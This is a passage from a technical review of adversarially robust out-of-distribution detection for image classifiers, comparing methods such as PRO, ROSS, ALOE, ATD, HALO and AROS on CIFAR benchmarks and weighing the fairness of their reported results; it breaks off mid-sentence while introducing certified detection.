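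The next table gives averages over the six OOD sets for an ordinary ResNet-18 and a network called LRR. Chen and colleagues use OpenOOD's version of FPR95, which treats OOD images as positive.

| Detector | FPR95, ordinary (%) | FPR95, LRR (%) | AUROC, ordinary (%) | AUROC, LRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.21 | 32.85 | 89.83 | 91.63 |
| GEN | 41.04 | 42.85 | 90.30 | 92.14 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.52 | 30.04 | 92.19 | 93.27 |
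| Mahalanobis | 38.11 | 66.81 | 87.88 | 74.92 |
| ODIN | 63.81 | 68.73 | 86.26 | 78.77 |
| PRO with MSP | 31.38 | 26.36 | 90.06 | 91.62 |
| PRO with GEN | 29.60 | 19.82 | 91.79 | 95.00 |

PRO with GEN has by far the lowest FPR95 on the robust LRR network. But the Mahalanobis score loses 13 points of AUROC on that network, and ODIN loses more than seven.

The averages also obscure the fact that MSP and GEN do worse on SVHN with the LRR network than with the ordinary one. MSP's FPR95 falls on the other five OOD sets but rises from 25.82% to 38.49% on SVHN, where GEN's rises from 28.14% to 63.77%. Adding PRO to GEN lowers its FPR95 on SVHN to 12.98% with the LRR network. The ordinary network's figures are averages of three training runs, while LRR's come from one, so part of the change on SVHN could be due to chance.

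### Was the robust network adversarially trained?

Chen and colleagues chose their robust networks mainly from RobustBench's ranking of robustness to common corruptions. LRR is the name of a pruning method, but they describe it as adversarially trained and take its success as evidence that adversarial robustness helps detection.

LRR stands for learning rate rewinding. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues used it in *A Winning Hand* (2021) to find networks that are small, accurate and robust to corruption. They trained a network fully, removed a fifth of the remaining weights, returned the learning rate to an early value and trained again from the current weights. After about 14 rounds, only 4% of the weights remained.

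Their best-documented single LRR network is a WideResNet-18 with 96% of its weights removed, and it appears to be the one in the PRO experiments. They trained it with AugMix, and it classified 91.24% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. Neither the pruning nor AugMix involves adversarial examples. They contrast their method with an earlier one that needed compute-intensive adversarial training.

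The LRR network therefore differs from the ordinary ResNet-18 in architecture, pruning and augmentation, but apparently not in adversarial training. Its better results could come from any of these differences. Testing an ordinary WideResNet-18 with and without AugMix, and with and without pruning, would separate their effects.

Chen and colleagues tested PRO on three other robust CIFAR-10 networks, where it made little difference. The first two in the table are ensembles from Diffenderfer and colleagues that combine networks trained with AugMix and networks trained with Gaussian noise. The second ensemble's weights are restricted to two values. The third network is a ResNeXt trained with AugMix.

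| Network | GEN, FPR95 (%) | PRO with GEN, FPR95 (%) | GEN, AUROC (%) | PRO with GEN, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRR ensemble | 21.42 | 23.91 | 93.67 | 94.13 |
| Binary ensemble | 25.15 | 27.21 | 92.60 | 92.68 |
| AugMix ResNeXt | 24.23 | 23.92 | 93.22 | 93.36 |

PRO lowered GEN's FPR95 by 23 points on the single LRR network but raised it slightly on both ensembles. Even without PRO, GEN performed much better on these three networks than on the ordinary ResNet-18, where its FPR95 was 41.04%. The results support a link between corruption robustness and detection more strongly than they support PRO, though the link may be partly due to ensembling and the larger architectures.

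The AugMix ResNeXt also complicates the earlier finding that AugMix weakens detection on CIFAR-10. With MSP, it reached a mean AUROC of 92.26%, compared with 89.83% for the ordinary ResNet-18. The architectures differ, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained their AugMix network without the method's standard penalty for giving different predictions to different edits of the same photograph. Leaving out that penalty might have affected detection.

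The PRO experiments include no network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so they cannot overturn the evidence that such training usually weakens detection. PRO might help such a network, but only if the scores of unfamiliar images remained less stable than those of familiar ones. Strong adversarial training could make both sets of scores so stable that changing pixels by a third of a level would move neither. Running PRO on CIFAR-10 networks trained at a range of perturbation budgets would show which effect is larger. ImageNet would be a poor place to start, because PRO improves detection only slightly there, even for ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to familiar images' scores being less stable when there are more classes.

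### What the proof guarantees

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect PRO to work with robust networks. They prove that a low adversarial loss keeps confidence high on familiar images, even after the worst permitted change. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be an upper bound on the average adversarial loss. The argument runs:

1. The loss is $-\log p_y$, so the average of the lowest $\log p_y$ that the attacker can reach is above $-\mathcal{E}$.
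2. MSP is the largest probability and so is never below $p_y$. The same bound therefore applies to the logarithm of MSP.
3. The exponential function is convex, so the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality).

Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{MSP}(x+\delta)\right] > e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

The proof in the paper assumes that the top class is the true class, but step 2 makes this assumption unnecessary.

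The bound is correct but loose. With an adversarial loss of 1.2, it guarantees an average confidence of only 0.30, and with ten classes MSP can never fall below 0.10. To guarantee 0.90, the loss would have to be below 0.105. Chen and colleagues derive a similar bound for the entropy score. With a loss of 1.2, it guarantees an average score of at least −2.15, and the lowest possible score is −2.30.

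Average confidence is also the wrong quantity for assessing FPR95 in its usual form. Suppose the attacker can lower the confidence on a tenth of familiar images to 0.10, with all ten classes equally likely, while the rest keep 0.99 on the correct class. The average loss is about 0.24, so the bound guarantees an average confidence of at least 0.79. But to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector has to set its threshold at 0.10, the lowest possible confidence, and it then accepts every unfamiliar image too.

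The larger gap is that the bound concerns only familiar images. A network that was 99% confident about every image would satisfy the bound whenever its labels were right, but its detector would be useless. For PRO to work, the scores of unfamiliar images must also fall further than those of familiar ones. Chen and colleagues argue that they should, because training does not encourage robustness on images it does not include. This is plausible, but robustness can spread to unfamiliar images, as it did in the TRADES network that partly resisted OOD→ID attacks without training on outliers. Their direct evidence is a plot of score changes on the LRR network, in which the scores of unfamiliar images shift more. They found the same pattern in ordinary networks, so it does not depend on adversarial training.

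### Random noise instead of gradients

PRO's one-directional search makes it vulnerable to attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues found that PRO with GEN had an AUROC of 55.99% when the attacker lowered the scores of ID images, but only 10.54% when the attacker raised the scores of OOD images. Their own detector, ROSS, replaces the gradient steps with random noise and favours neither direction.

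ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an image and scores each with an existing detector such as GEN. It takes the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $s$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from $m$. A threshold $t$ marks the lowest 5% of median scores on held-out ID images. If $m$ is at or below $t$, the final score is simply $m$. Otherwise it is

$$t + (m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

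with λ usually set to 0.05. For example, let $t$ be 0.60. An image with a median of 0.90 and a deviation of 0.01 gets 2.40, while one with the same median and a deviation of 0.10 gets 1.05. The bonus rewards stability, but only in images that already look familiar. An image with a median of 0.40 stays at 0.40 however stable its score is. Without this condition, the detector would reward unfamiliar images on which the network is consistently unsure.

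The amount of noise determines how much ordinary detection performance ROSS loses in exchange for robustness. The table gives mean AUROC over the same six OOD sets, with attacks of 40 PGD steps at 8/255. The AUROC for plain GEN without attack comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the same type of OpenOOD network.

| Detector | No attack (%) | ID→OOD (%) | OOD→ID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GEN | 90.30 | 26.04 | 3.51 |
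| ROSS with GEN, noise 0.025 | 91.15 | 44.82 | 18.94 |
| ROSS with GEN, noise 0.05 | 89.55 | 54.90 | 43.85 |
| ROSS with GEN, noise 0.1 | 84.72 | 56.85 | 54.32 |
| ROSS with GEN, noise 0.25 | 58.84 | 55.80 | 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues chose noise of 0.1, which raises AUROC under the OOD→ID attack from 3.51% to 54.32% but lowers performance on unmodified images by 5.6 points. Despite this large improvement, detection under attack is still only slightly better than guessing. Noise of 0.05 may be a better choice for a user who rarely expects an attack, since it provides much of the protection and lowers performance by less than one point. ROSS leaves the classifier unchanged, so clean accuracy does not fall, but the predicted labels remain as easy to attack.

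Most of ROSS's detection ability comes from the median rather than the stability bonus. On unmodified CIFAR-10 and OOD images, the median alone has a mean AUROC of 83.73%, about one point below ROSS, although adding the bonus lowers FPR95 from 53.79% to 45.77%. Stability alone has a mean AUROC of only 70.45%. This falls to 34.35% with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and 38.44% with ImageNet, so GEN scores were usually more stable on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones in those two cases. The idea behind both PRO and ROSS, that unfamiliar images have less stable scores, therefore does not hold in general.

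On CIFAR-100, ROSS also lowers AUROC on unmodified images by more and gives less protection against attacks. Its mean AUROC on unmodified images is 69.83%, compared with 80.23% for plain GEN in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Under the OOD→ID attack at 8/255, it reaches 43.94%, up from 5.87% but still below chance.

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the main attack follows the gradient of GEN and does not account for the added noise. Stoica and colleagues therefore also attacked ROSS itself using expectation over transformation, an adaptive method that averages gradients over random noise. They ran it at 4/255 on a version of ROSS with five noisy copies. It was weaker than the main attack, with AUROC about three points higher and FPR95 about seven points lower. Black-box attacks could not reliably lower the detector's performance within 8/255.

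They argue that the gradient of GEN gives the attacker a precise direction, while averaging over a few noisy copies gives only a poor estimate of one. That may be why the adaptive attack did worse, but it also makes this attack weak evidence about the worst case. An attacker who knows how ROSS works can always use the ordinary attack instead. A more demanding test would start from the images the ordinary attack found, average over many more noisy copies, and keep a change only if it moved the ROSS score further in the attacker's direction.

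## What does training for both goals achieve, and at what price?

Training one system both to be robust and to detect unfamiliar images recovers most of the detection performance that adversarial training alone loses. It lowers classification accuracy only slightly more than training for robustness alone does. HALO, which has the most complete published tests, detects unmodified OOD images about as well as an ordinary CIFAR-10 network does. Its clean accuracy is about 84%, roughly nine points below an ordinary network's. When an attacker alters every image, HALO stays above chance on five of six OOD sets, but with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, neither HALO nor any of its competitors does.

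### Attacking only the outliers

Most of these methods start from outlier exposure and differ in which images they attack during training. The loss is a sum of two averages, one over labelled ID images $x$ and one over training outliers $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}(x')\big]$$

The weight λ sets the importance of the outliers. The loss on outliers is the cross-entropy against the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which is smallest when the network gives all classes the same probability. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.30, while an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives a loss of 4.15.

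| Method | Loss on ID images | Loss on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | $\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'),\mathcal{U})$ |
| ACET | $\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)$ | $\max_\delta \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'+\delta),\mathcal{U})$ |
| ALOE and RATIO | $\max_\delta \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$ | $\max_\delta \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'+\delta),\mathcal{U})$ |

ACET (2019) was one of the first attempts to train for both goals. At each training step, it uses PGD to search for the change to an outlier that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to be less confident on the changed outlier. ATOM (2021) adds an extra class for outliers, so a ten-class classifier has eleven outputs, and uses the probability of that class as the detection score. It attacks only some of the outliers during training, moving them towards the boundary of the extra class.

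Neither method attacks ID images during training, which is why ATOM failed against attacks on them in the SVHN tests. It did even worse under attack with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.39% on unmodified images, better than any of the methods built to resist attacks on both ID and OOD images, but it fell to 3.33% when they attacked the CIFAR-10 images and to 0.11% when they attacked both sets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found a similar drop with other OOD sets, from an average of 98.3% without an attack to 6.7% with both ID and OOD images attacked.

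### Attacking both sides

ALOE closes this gap by attacking the ID images too. RATIO uses the same loss but limits the attacks by the ℓ2 norm instead of ALOE's ℓ∞ norm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that developed PRO, introduced ALOE in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. They also trained networks with only part of the loss, which makes it possible to measure each part's effect on accuracy separately.

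The next table gives their results for a DenseNet. The AUROCs are averages over six OOD sets, with MSP as the score and CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. All attacks have a budget of 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (%) | AUROC, no attack (%) | AUROC, both attacked (%) | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.08 | 25.38 | 91.61 | 10.34 | 75.26 |
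| Outlier exposure | 94.59 | 28.94 | 98.54 | 25.13 | 74.45 |
| Adversarial training | 92.97 | 84.81 | 87.23 | 66.73 | 70.58 |
| Adversarial training with unattacked outliers | 93.35 | 78.60 | 97.76 | 78.39 | 72.56 |
| ALOE | 93.89 | 84.02 | 98.34 | 91.26 | 71.62 |

Adversarial training alone lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on CIFAR-100. ALOE, which adds attacked outliers, regains about a point on each dataset. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so gains of that size may be chance, but there is no sign that the outlier objective lowers accuracy on these two datasets. On a third dataset, German traffic signs, ALOE's clean accuracy was 0.3 points lower than that of adversarial training alone, and its robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

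The detection columns show the benefit of training with outliers. On unmodified images, adversarial training alone lowers AUROC by more than four points even at this tiny budget, while ALOE comes within 0.2 points of plain outlier exposure. ALOE also keeps an AUROC of 91.26% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are attacked, where plain outlier exposure drops to 25.13%.

Two features of the experiment favour the method. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, so they are unusually close to the ID images. The attack budget of 1/255 is also only an eighth of the usual one. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 4/255, ALOE's AUROC under attack fell to 75.52%. At 8/255, with a different network and different outliers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured only 35.06% on SVHN and 31.93% on CIFAR-100.

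### A discriminator on robust features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues thought that a fixed set of outliers could never cover everything a detector might meet. Their method, ATD, therefore adds a generator that invents more outliers. It also separates the two jobs, leaving classification to one network and training a second one to detect:

1. Train a robust classifier with HAT and remove its last layer, which leaves a feature extractor $\phi$.
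2. Train a generator $G$ to turn random noise $z$ into artificial feature vectors that look like those of ID images.
3. Train a discriminator $D$ to give high values to the features of ID images and low values to those of real outliers and to the generator's inventions.
4. During step 3, attack the ID images and the real outliers, but not the generated features.

In symbols, the generator and the discriminator play the game

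$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(\phi(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(\phi(x'+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

with α set to 0.5. The generated features need no attack, Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue, because the generator is already trying to fool the discriminator. It produces features instead of images because features have far fewer dimensions, which makes the notoriously unstable training of such pairs easier.

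They also tested the components separately. With features from an ordinary classifier, AUROC was 70.6% without an attack and 2.9% with both sides attacked. With HAT's features and a discriminator trained without attacks, it was 94.7% without an attack and 51.1% with both sides attacked. The full method reached 94.3% and 69.3%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the robust features. Attacking the discriminator's training images raises AUROC under attack by another 18 points and lowers it on unmodified images by less than half a point.

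These averages cover eight OOD sets, some of them easy. AUROC on MNIST digits was 98.8% without an attack and 90.2% with both sides attacked, whereas on CIFAR-100 it was 82.0% and 38.0%. The feature extractor had also learned from hundreds of thousands of extra images with guessed labels, and the competing methods did not have these images. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained ATD without them, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 80.11% without an attack and 34.95% with both sides attacked.

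ATD's discriminator does not change the classifier, so the loss in accuracy is the same as HAT's. A HAT ResNet-18 trained with the recipe of Lyons Keenan and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 83.64%.

### HALO's loss

HALO returns to a single network. It applies the idea behind TRADES, that robust error is natural error plus boundary error, to the detector as well as the classifier. A detector gets some unmodified images wrong, and an attacker can push others across its threshold. If the detection score depends only on the entropy of the network's output, the same weights can reduce both kinds of error for both tasks. The loss on ID images is HAT's, with weights $\beta_1$ on the KL term and γ on the helper term. The loss on outliers is

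$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,\mathcal{U}\big) + \beta_2 \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x'+\delta)\big)$$

and the trainer minimises the average ID loss plus η times the average outlier loss. The outlier loss asks the network to be uncertain about an outlier and to stay uncertain when an attacker alters it. In most of the experiments $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ share a single value, β.

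The attacker's objective is the same in both losses, but its effect differs between ID images and outliers. The network becomes confident about ID images, so an attacker can usually change the output most by making it less certain, which amounts to an ID→OOD attack. On outliers the output is nearly uniform, so almost any large change makes it more peaked, as in an OOD→ID attack. Training therefore exposes the network to both detection attacks without a separate procedure for each.

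The second outlier term is stricter than detection requires. Suppose an attack changes the output for an outlier from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 50% and 20%. The entropy and the detection score stay the same, but the KL divergence is 0.10, so the term still penalises the network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues accept this because the term works well in practice and matches the one for ID images.

They also tried a helper term for the outliers, but it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.55% to 42.84%, and AUROC with both ID and OOD images attacked from 60.41% to 51.13%. They attribute this to the helper examples, which deliberately narrow the margin. A narrower margin is useful around ID images, since the test images come from the same source, but the training outliers only stand in for unknown test images and need the wider margin.

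### What HALO gains

All the networks in the next comparison were trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacks used 40 PGD steps with perturbations of at most 8/255. Methods that need outliers for training used TIN597.

| Method | Training outliers | SVHN, no attack (%) | SVHN, both attacked (%) | CIFAR-100, no attack (%) | CIFAR-100, both attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | Yes | 98.89 | 0.03 | 91.39 | 0.11 |
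| TRADES | No | 80.11 | 51.83 | 71.74 | 44.45 |
| ALOE | Yes | 79.84 | 35.06 | 73.78 | 31.93 |
| Shao and colleagues' defence | No | 86.49 | 45.01 | 74.54 | 33.23 |
| ATD | Yes | 86.59 | 37.57 | 80.11 | 34.95 |
| HALO | Yes | 94.59 | 61.92 | 83.44 | 48.85 |

HALO has the highest AUROC under the two-sided attack on both sets, and on unmodified images only ATOM and plain outlier exposure score higher than HALO. HALO also leads under the two-sided attack on three of the other four sets. On the fourth, MNIST, ATD reaches 95.46% and HALO 77.10%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's discriminator is overfitted to such simple images.

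On unmodified images, HALO has a mean AUROC of 91.1% over the six sets, compared with 96.6% for plain outlier exposure, which uses the same outliers. Training for robustness therefore lowers AUROC by about 5.5 points. HALO still scores slightly higher than OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-18, which reaches 90.3% with the same GEN score but was not trained on outliers. This is because the outliers raise AUROC by about 6.3 points, slightly more than robustness lowers it.

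ALOE does worse than TRADES under the two-sided attack, even though ALOE attacks outliers in training and TRADES does not. The form of ALOE's loss may be the reason. Averaged over the six sets, ALOE reached 35.9% with both sides attacked, HALO without its helper term reached 58.8%, and the full HALO reached 60.4%. Most of the improvement over ALOE therefore came with the switch from attacked cross-entropy to the KL terms. The weight on the outliers may also have contributed, since HALO uses η = 2, compared with λ = 0.5 in the original ALOE experiments.

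A detector with an AUROC of 83% can still perform poorly in use. On CIFAR-100, HALO's FPR95 was 57% for unmodified images and 84% under the two-sided attack.

### The price in accuracy

To separate the effects of the components, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose weights that gave the networks similar robust accuracy, then compared their other results. The figures are averages of three runs at 8/255, and the AUROCs are also averaged over the OOD sets.

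| ID dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | AUROC, no attack (%) | AUROC, both attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 80.57 | 47.98 | 71.94 | 46.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 83.64 | 47.62 | 76.34 | 43.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | HALO without helper | 83.40 | 47.10 | 90.21 | 58.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | HALO | 84.22 | 47.55 | 92.04 | 60.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.99 | 22.80 | 69.52 | 30.04 |
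| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 58.29 | 23.25 | 69.72 | 29.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | HALO without helper | 60.44 | 22.88 | 77.22 | 26.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | HALO | 60.54 | 22.78 | 77.24 | 30.05 |

HALO without its helper term is TRADES plus the two outlier terms, and both networks used the same β. On CIFAR-10, adding the outlier terms raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9. It also raised AUROC by 18 points on unmodified images and by nearly 13 under attack. Adding outliers to HAT, which turns it into HALO, left both accuracies almost unchanged. So at the full budget, too, the outlier objective barely lowers accuracy.

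Training for robustness reduces accuracy far more. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, nearly nine points more than HALO and more than twelve points more than TRADES. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary network's result comes from another source, which used a different training recipe.

Outliers probably help accuracy because they act as extra unlabelled data. The loss term that keeps the output steady needs no label, so training on outliers can make the network less sensitive to small input changes, just as training on ID images can. Raghunathan and colleagues similarly found that unlabelled photographs reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

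Lyons Keenan and colleagues started from η = 2, β = 3 and γ = 0.5 and varied one setting at a time. Raising η, the weight on outliers, improved AUROC with and without attacks but slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Training with some outliers is better for accuracy than training with none, but weighting them more heavily begins to shift training away from classification.

The robustness weight β has a larger effect. Lowering it raises clean accuracy and AUROC on unmodified images, but lowers AUROC under the two-sided attack. Raising it from 3 to 6 increased AUROC when both sides were attacked but reduced it when only one was, probably because the network started from a lower AUROC on unmodified images. A β of 3 is therefore the better choice if the only concern is disguised OOD images.

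Giving the two sides different weights, to favour one kind of protection, improved AUROC only slightly over equal weights of 3. Under ID→OOD attacks, the best setting ($\beta_1$ = 3, $\beta_2$ = 2) gave an AUROC of 77.99%, compared with 77.58% for equal weights. Under OOD→ID attacks, $\beta_1$ = 2 and $\beta_2$ = 5 gave 80.73%, compared with 80.14% for equal weights.

HALO also increases computing time. Each training step runs ten PGD steps on 128 ID images and 128 outliers, about twice the attack computation of TRADES. Training a ResNet-18 still takes only an hour and a quarter on one H100 GPU.

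### Harder and easier datasets

The outliers helped much less on CIFAR-100. HALO's AUROC on unmodified images was nearly eight points higher than that of TRADES, but when both ID and OOD images were attacked, both methods scored about 30%, well below chance. With TinyImageNet as the ID dataset, HALO again fell below chance on every OOD set when both ID and OOD images were attacked, even though the attack budget was only 2/255.

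Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked whether HALO does worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because CIFAR-100 has more classes. They trained it on the first 25, 50, 75 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, mean AUROC was 36% for 25 classes and 30% for 100, so using a quarter of the classes closed only a small part of the gap with CIFAR-10. But each class still had only 500 training images, and a shortage of images per class could also explain the result. Training HALO on CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class would be a simple way to test this.

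OOD detection is much easier on German traffic signs. With surface textures as the OOD images, HALO reached 99.75% on unmodified images and 94.25% when both the in-distribution and OOD images were attacked at 8/255. TRADES reached 93.79% and 59.52%. This is close to the best case, because signs have bold, standardised shapes and textures look nothing like them. The dataset has 43 classes, which is further evidence that having many classes does not by itself make joint training fail.

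### Doing without outside images

Collecting outliers is laborious, since none of them may show a known class, and the choice can bias the detector. Two later methods avoid the need. AROS comes from Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. It makes its own outliers in feature space:

1. Train a large classifier, a WideResNet-70-16, with ordinary adversarial training, and remove its last layer.
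2. Fit a normal distribution to the features of each class, and draw artificial outliers from its improbable regions.
3. Pass real and artificial features through a layer that moves them along a path given by a differential equation, $dz/dt = h(z)$.
4. Train this layer, and a final layer with two outputs, to send ID features to one resting point and outliers to another.

Extra terms in the loss encourage the resting points to be stable, so that a feature pushed slightly off course returns. In the simplest case the equation is $dz/dt = -(z-z^{*})$, where $z^{*}$ is the resting point. A displacement of 0.1 then shrinks to 0.0007 by time 5, the duration AROS uses. This stability is local, so if an attacker moves an unfamiliar image's features far enough to enter the region where features move towards the ID resting point, the layer will carry them there just as reliably.

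AROS's reported results are far better than HALO's. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC was 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 on both ID and OOD images. It was 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

One of the paper's ablations gives reason for caution. Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one, and AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% under the two-sided attack. The Mahalanobis score, applied to an ordinary classifier in the same experiments, fell to 4.3%. An attacker can evidently change an ordinary network's features a lot, and it is not obvious how a layer placed after them could undo that. Perhaps it does not, and PGD merely fails to find a perturbation that works, since a layer that strongly damps changes in the features could also make the attack's gradient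 vanish.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients, but this is only weak evidence against the suspicion. Against HALO with MSP, a version of Square Attack lowered two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-100 only to 68.56%, while PGD lowered it to 45.48%. A more direct check would ignore the added layers and alter an unfamiliar image until its features matched those of a particular CIFAR-10 photograph. Everything after the feature extractor would then have to treat the two images alike.

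The defence in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* also needs no outliers. Its network projects each image's features into two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and the training losses pull images of the same class together. Training alters the images with Jitter, an attack that adds noise to its own objective. The optimiser searches for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The detector uses the nearest-neighbour score.

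On unmodified images, this network reached a mean AUROC of 95.77% with CIFAR-10 as ID, against 96.11% for the same design trained without attacks or the special optimiser. Adversarial training alone lowered the figure to 94.88%, and the optimiser recovered most of the drop. The remaining drop is very small compared with the effect of TRADES on GEN. The distance-based score may partly explain this, as it also held up better than confidence on robust ImageNet networks. Jitter also scales its perturbation down once it has fooled the network, so the training attacks may have been milder than the budget allowed. The six OOD sets did not include CIFAR-100, and one was resized LSUN, whose common version a detector with no neural network can recognise.

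The results under attack are much less informative. AUROC fell by only about one point under PGD at 8/255, but the attacks were standard ten-step ones from a toolbox and appear to have targeted the predicted label. In the same experiments, AUROC under PGD was still 72.56% for ATOM and 73.58% for the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary network. Both fall close to zero when an attacker targets the detection score on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

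### Which comparisons are fair?

The papers' headline figures come from quite different tests. A dash marks a method whose main comparison covers detection only.

| Method | Outside data | Main attack | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 as ID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 80 Million Tiny Images | Detection score, both sides, 1/255, 10 steps | 93.89 |
| ATD | Food photographs, plus extra images for the classifier | Detection score, both sides, 8/255, 100 steps | – |
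| HALO | TIN597 | Detection score, both sides, 8/255, 40 steps | 84.22 |
| AROS | None | Detection score, both sides, 8/255, 1,000 steps | – |
| Sharpness-aware defence | None | Apparently the label, 8/255, 10 steps | – |

ALOE's accuracy is nearly ten points higher than HALO's only because ALOE's network had to resist an attack one-eighth as large. ATD's robust accuracy of 62.2% is higher than HALO's 47.55% largely because of the extra images, though ATD may also have been tested against an attack weaker than AutoAttack.

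An attack's target affects detection more than its number of steps does. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked, HALO's mean AUROC was 63.06% after five steps, 61.81% after 40 and 61.75% after 120. But changing the target from the label to the detection score can lower a detector's AUROC by tens of points.

The comparisons within HALO's ablation are the most trustworthy, because the networks share an architecture, a training schedule and an attack, and each result averages three runs. The comparison between HALO and ALOE is also reasonably fair, since both were trained on the same outliers. Comparing HALO with TRADES is a fair test of the two complete methods, but not of the losses alone, because only HALO was trained on outliers.

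Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared ATD and HALO a second time, giving both the extra images, a slightly different network and a longer training schedule. Excluding MNIST, ATD's mean AUROC with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked rose from 39.6% to 51.8%, while HALO's stayed at about 59%. ATD's original advantage therefore owed much to the extra data, and HALO's lead shrinks to about seven points when both methods have it.

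HALO and AROS have not been compared in one experiment, but both papers include ATD and report similar results for it. With CIFAR-100 as OOD and both in-distribution and OOD inputs attacked, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured 34.95% for ATD, and Mirzaei and Mathis measured 37.1%. On this test, HALO beats ATD by 14 points and AROS beats ATD by 43. The close agreement on ATD makes a generally weak attack an unlikely explanation for AROS's high figures. They could instead come from its much larger network, a real advance, or something specific to its design that obstructs gradients.

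The AROS paper gives identical figures for two baselines, ALOE and ATD, on LSUN and iSUN whether the ID dataset is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error. At least for ATD, the repeated figures are higher than those Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported with CIFAR-100 as ID, so the error does not favour AROS.

ROSS is an alternative to HALO that requires no retraining. Both have results with the GEN score on the same six OOD sets, with attacks of 40 PGD steps at 8/255. HALO's mean AUROC is about six points higher than ROSS's without an attack, 21 points higher under ID→OOD attacks and 25 points higher under OOD→ID attacks. However, HALO lowers clean accuracy by about nine points, while ROSS does not change it.

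## Can guarantees or generative classifiers lower the price?

A detector can have guaranteed robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the guarantees cover only attacks that make OOD images seem in-distribution, and the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 is close to chance. Classifiers that also model their training images have reduced the accuracy lost to robust training to about six points on CIFAR-10. The most robust of them might also be a good detector, but its developers did not test it on OOD images.

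### Bounds instead of attacks

Attacks give only an upper limit on a detector's worst-case AUROC. A certificate proves an upper limit on the score an OOD image can reach within the budget. This gives a lower limit on AUROC under OOD→ID attack, called the guaranteed AUROC.

Interval bound propagation computes such limits one layer at a time. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1. Its inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, so its output is 0.8. If an attacker can change each input by 0.1, the output is highest when the first input rises to 0.6 and the second falls to 0.2:

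$$2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1$$

The opposite changes give the lowest output, 0.5. The next layer takes the interval from 0.5 to 1.1 as its input, and the process repeats at each layer up to the logits.

The bounds are exact for one neuron but too wide for most networks. Suppose two neurons compute the same value and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method treats the two intervals as independent and returns a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Such errors build up with depth, so the method works best on shallow networks.

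### Capping confidence around outliers

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used these intervals to train a classifier called GOOD. For every pair of classes, they compute an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on how far logit $k$ can exceed logit $l$ within the budget. The confidence then cannot exceed

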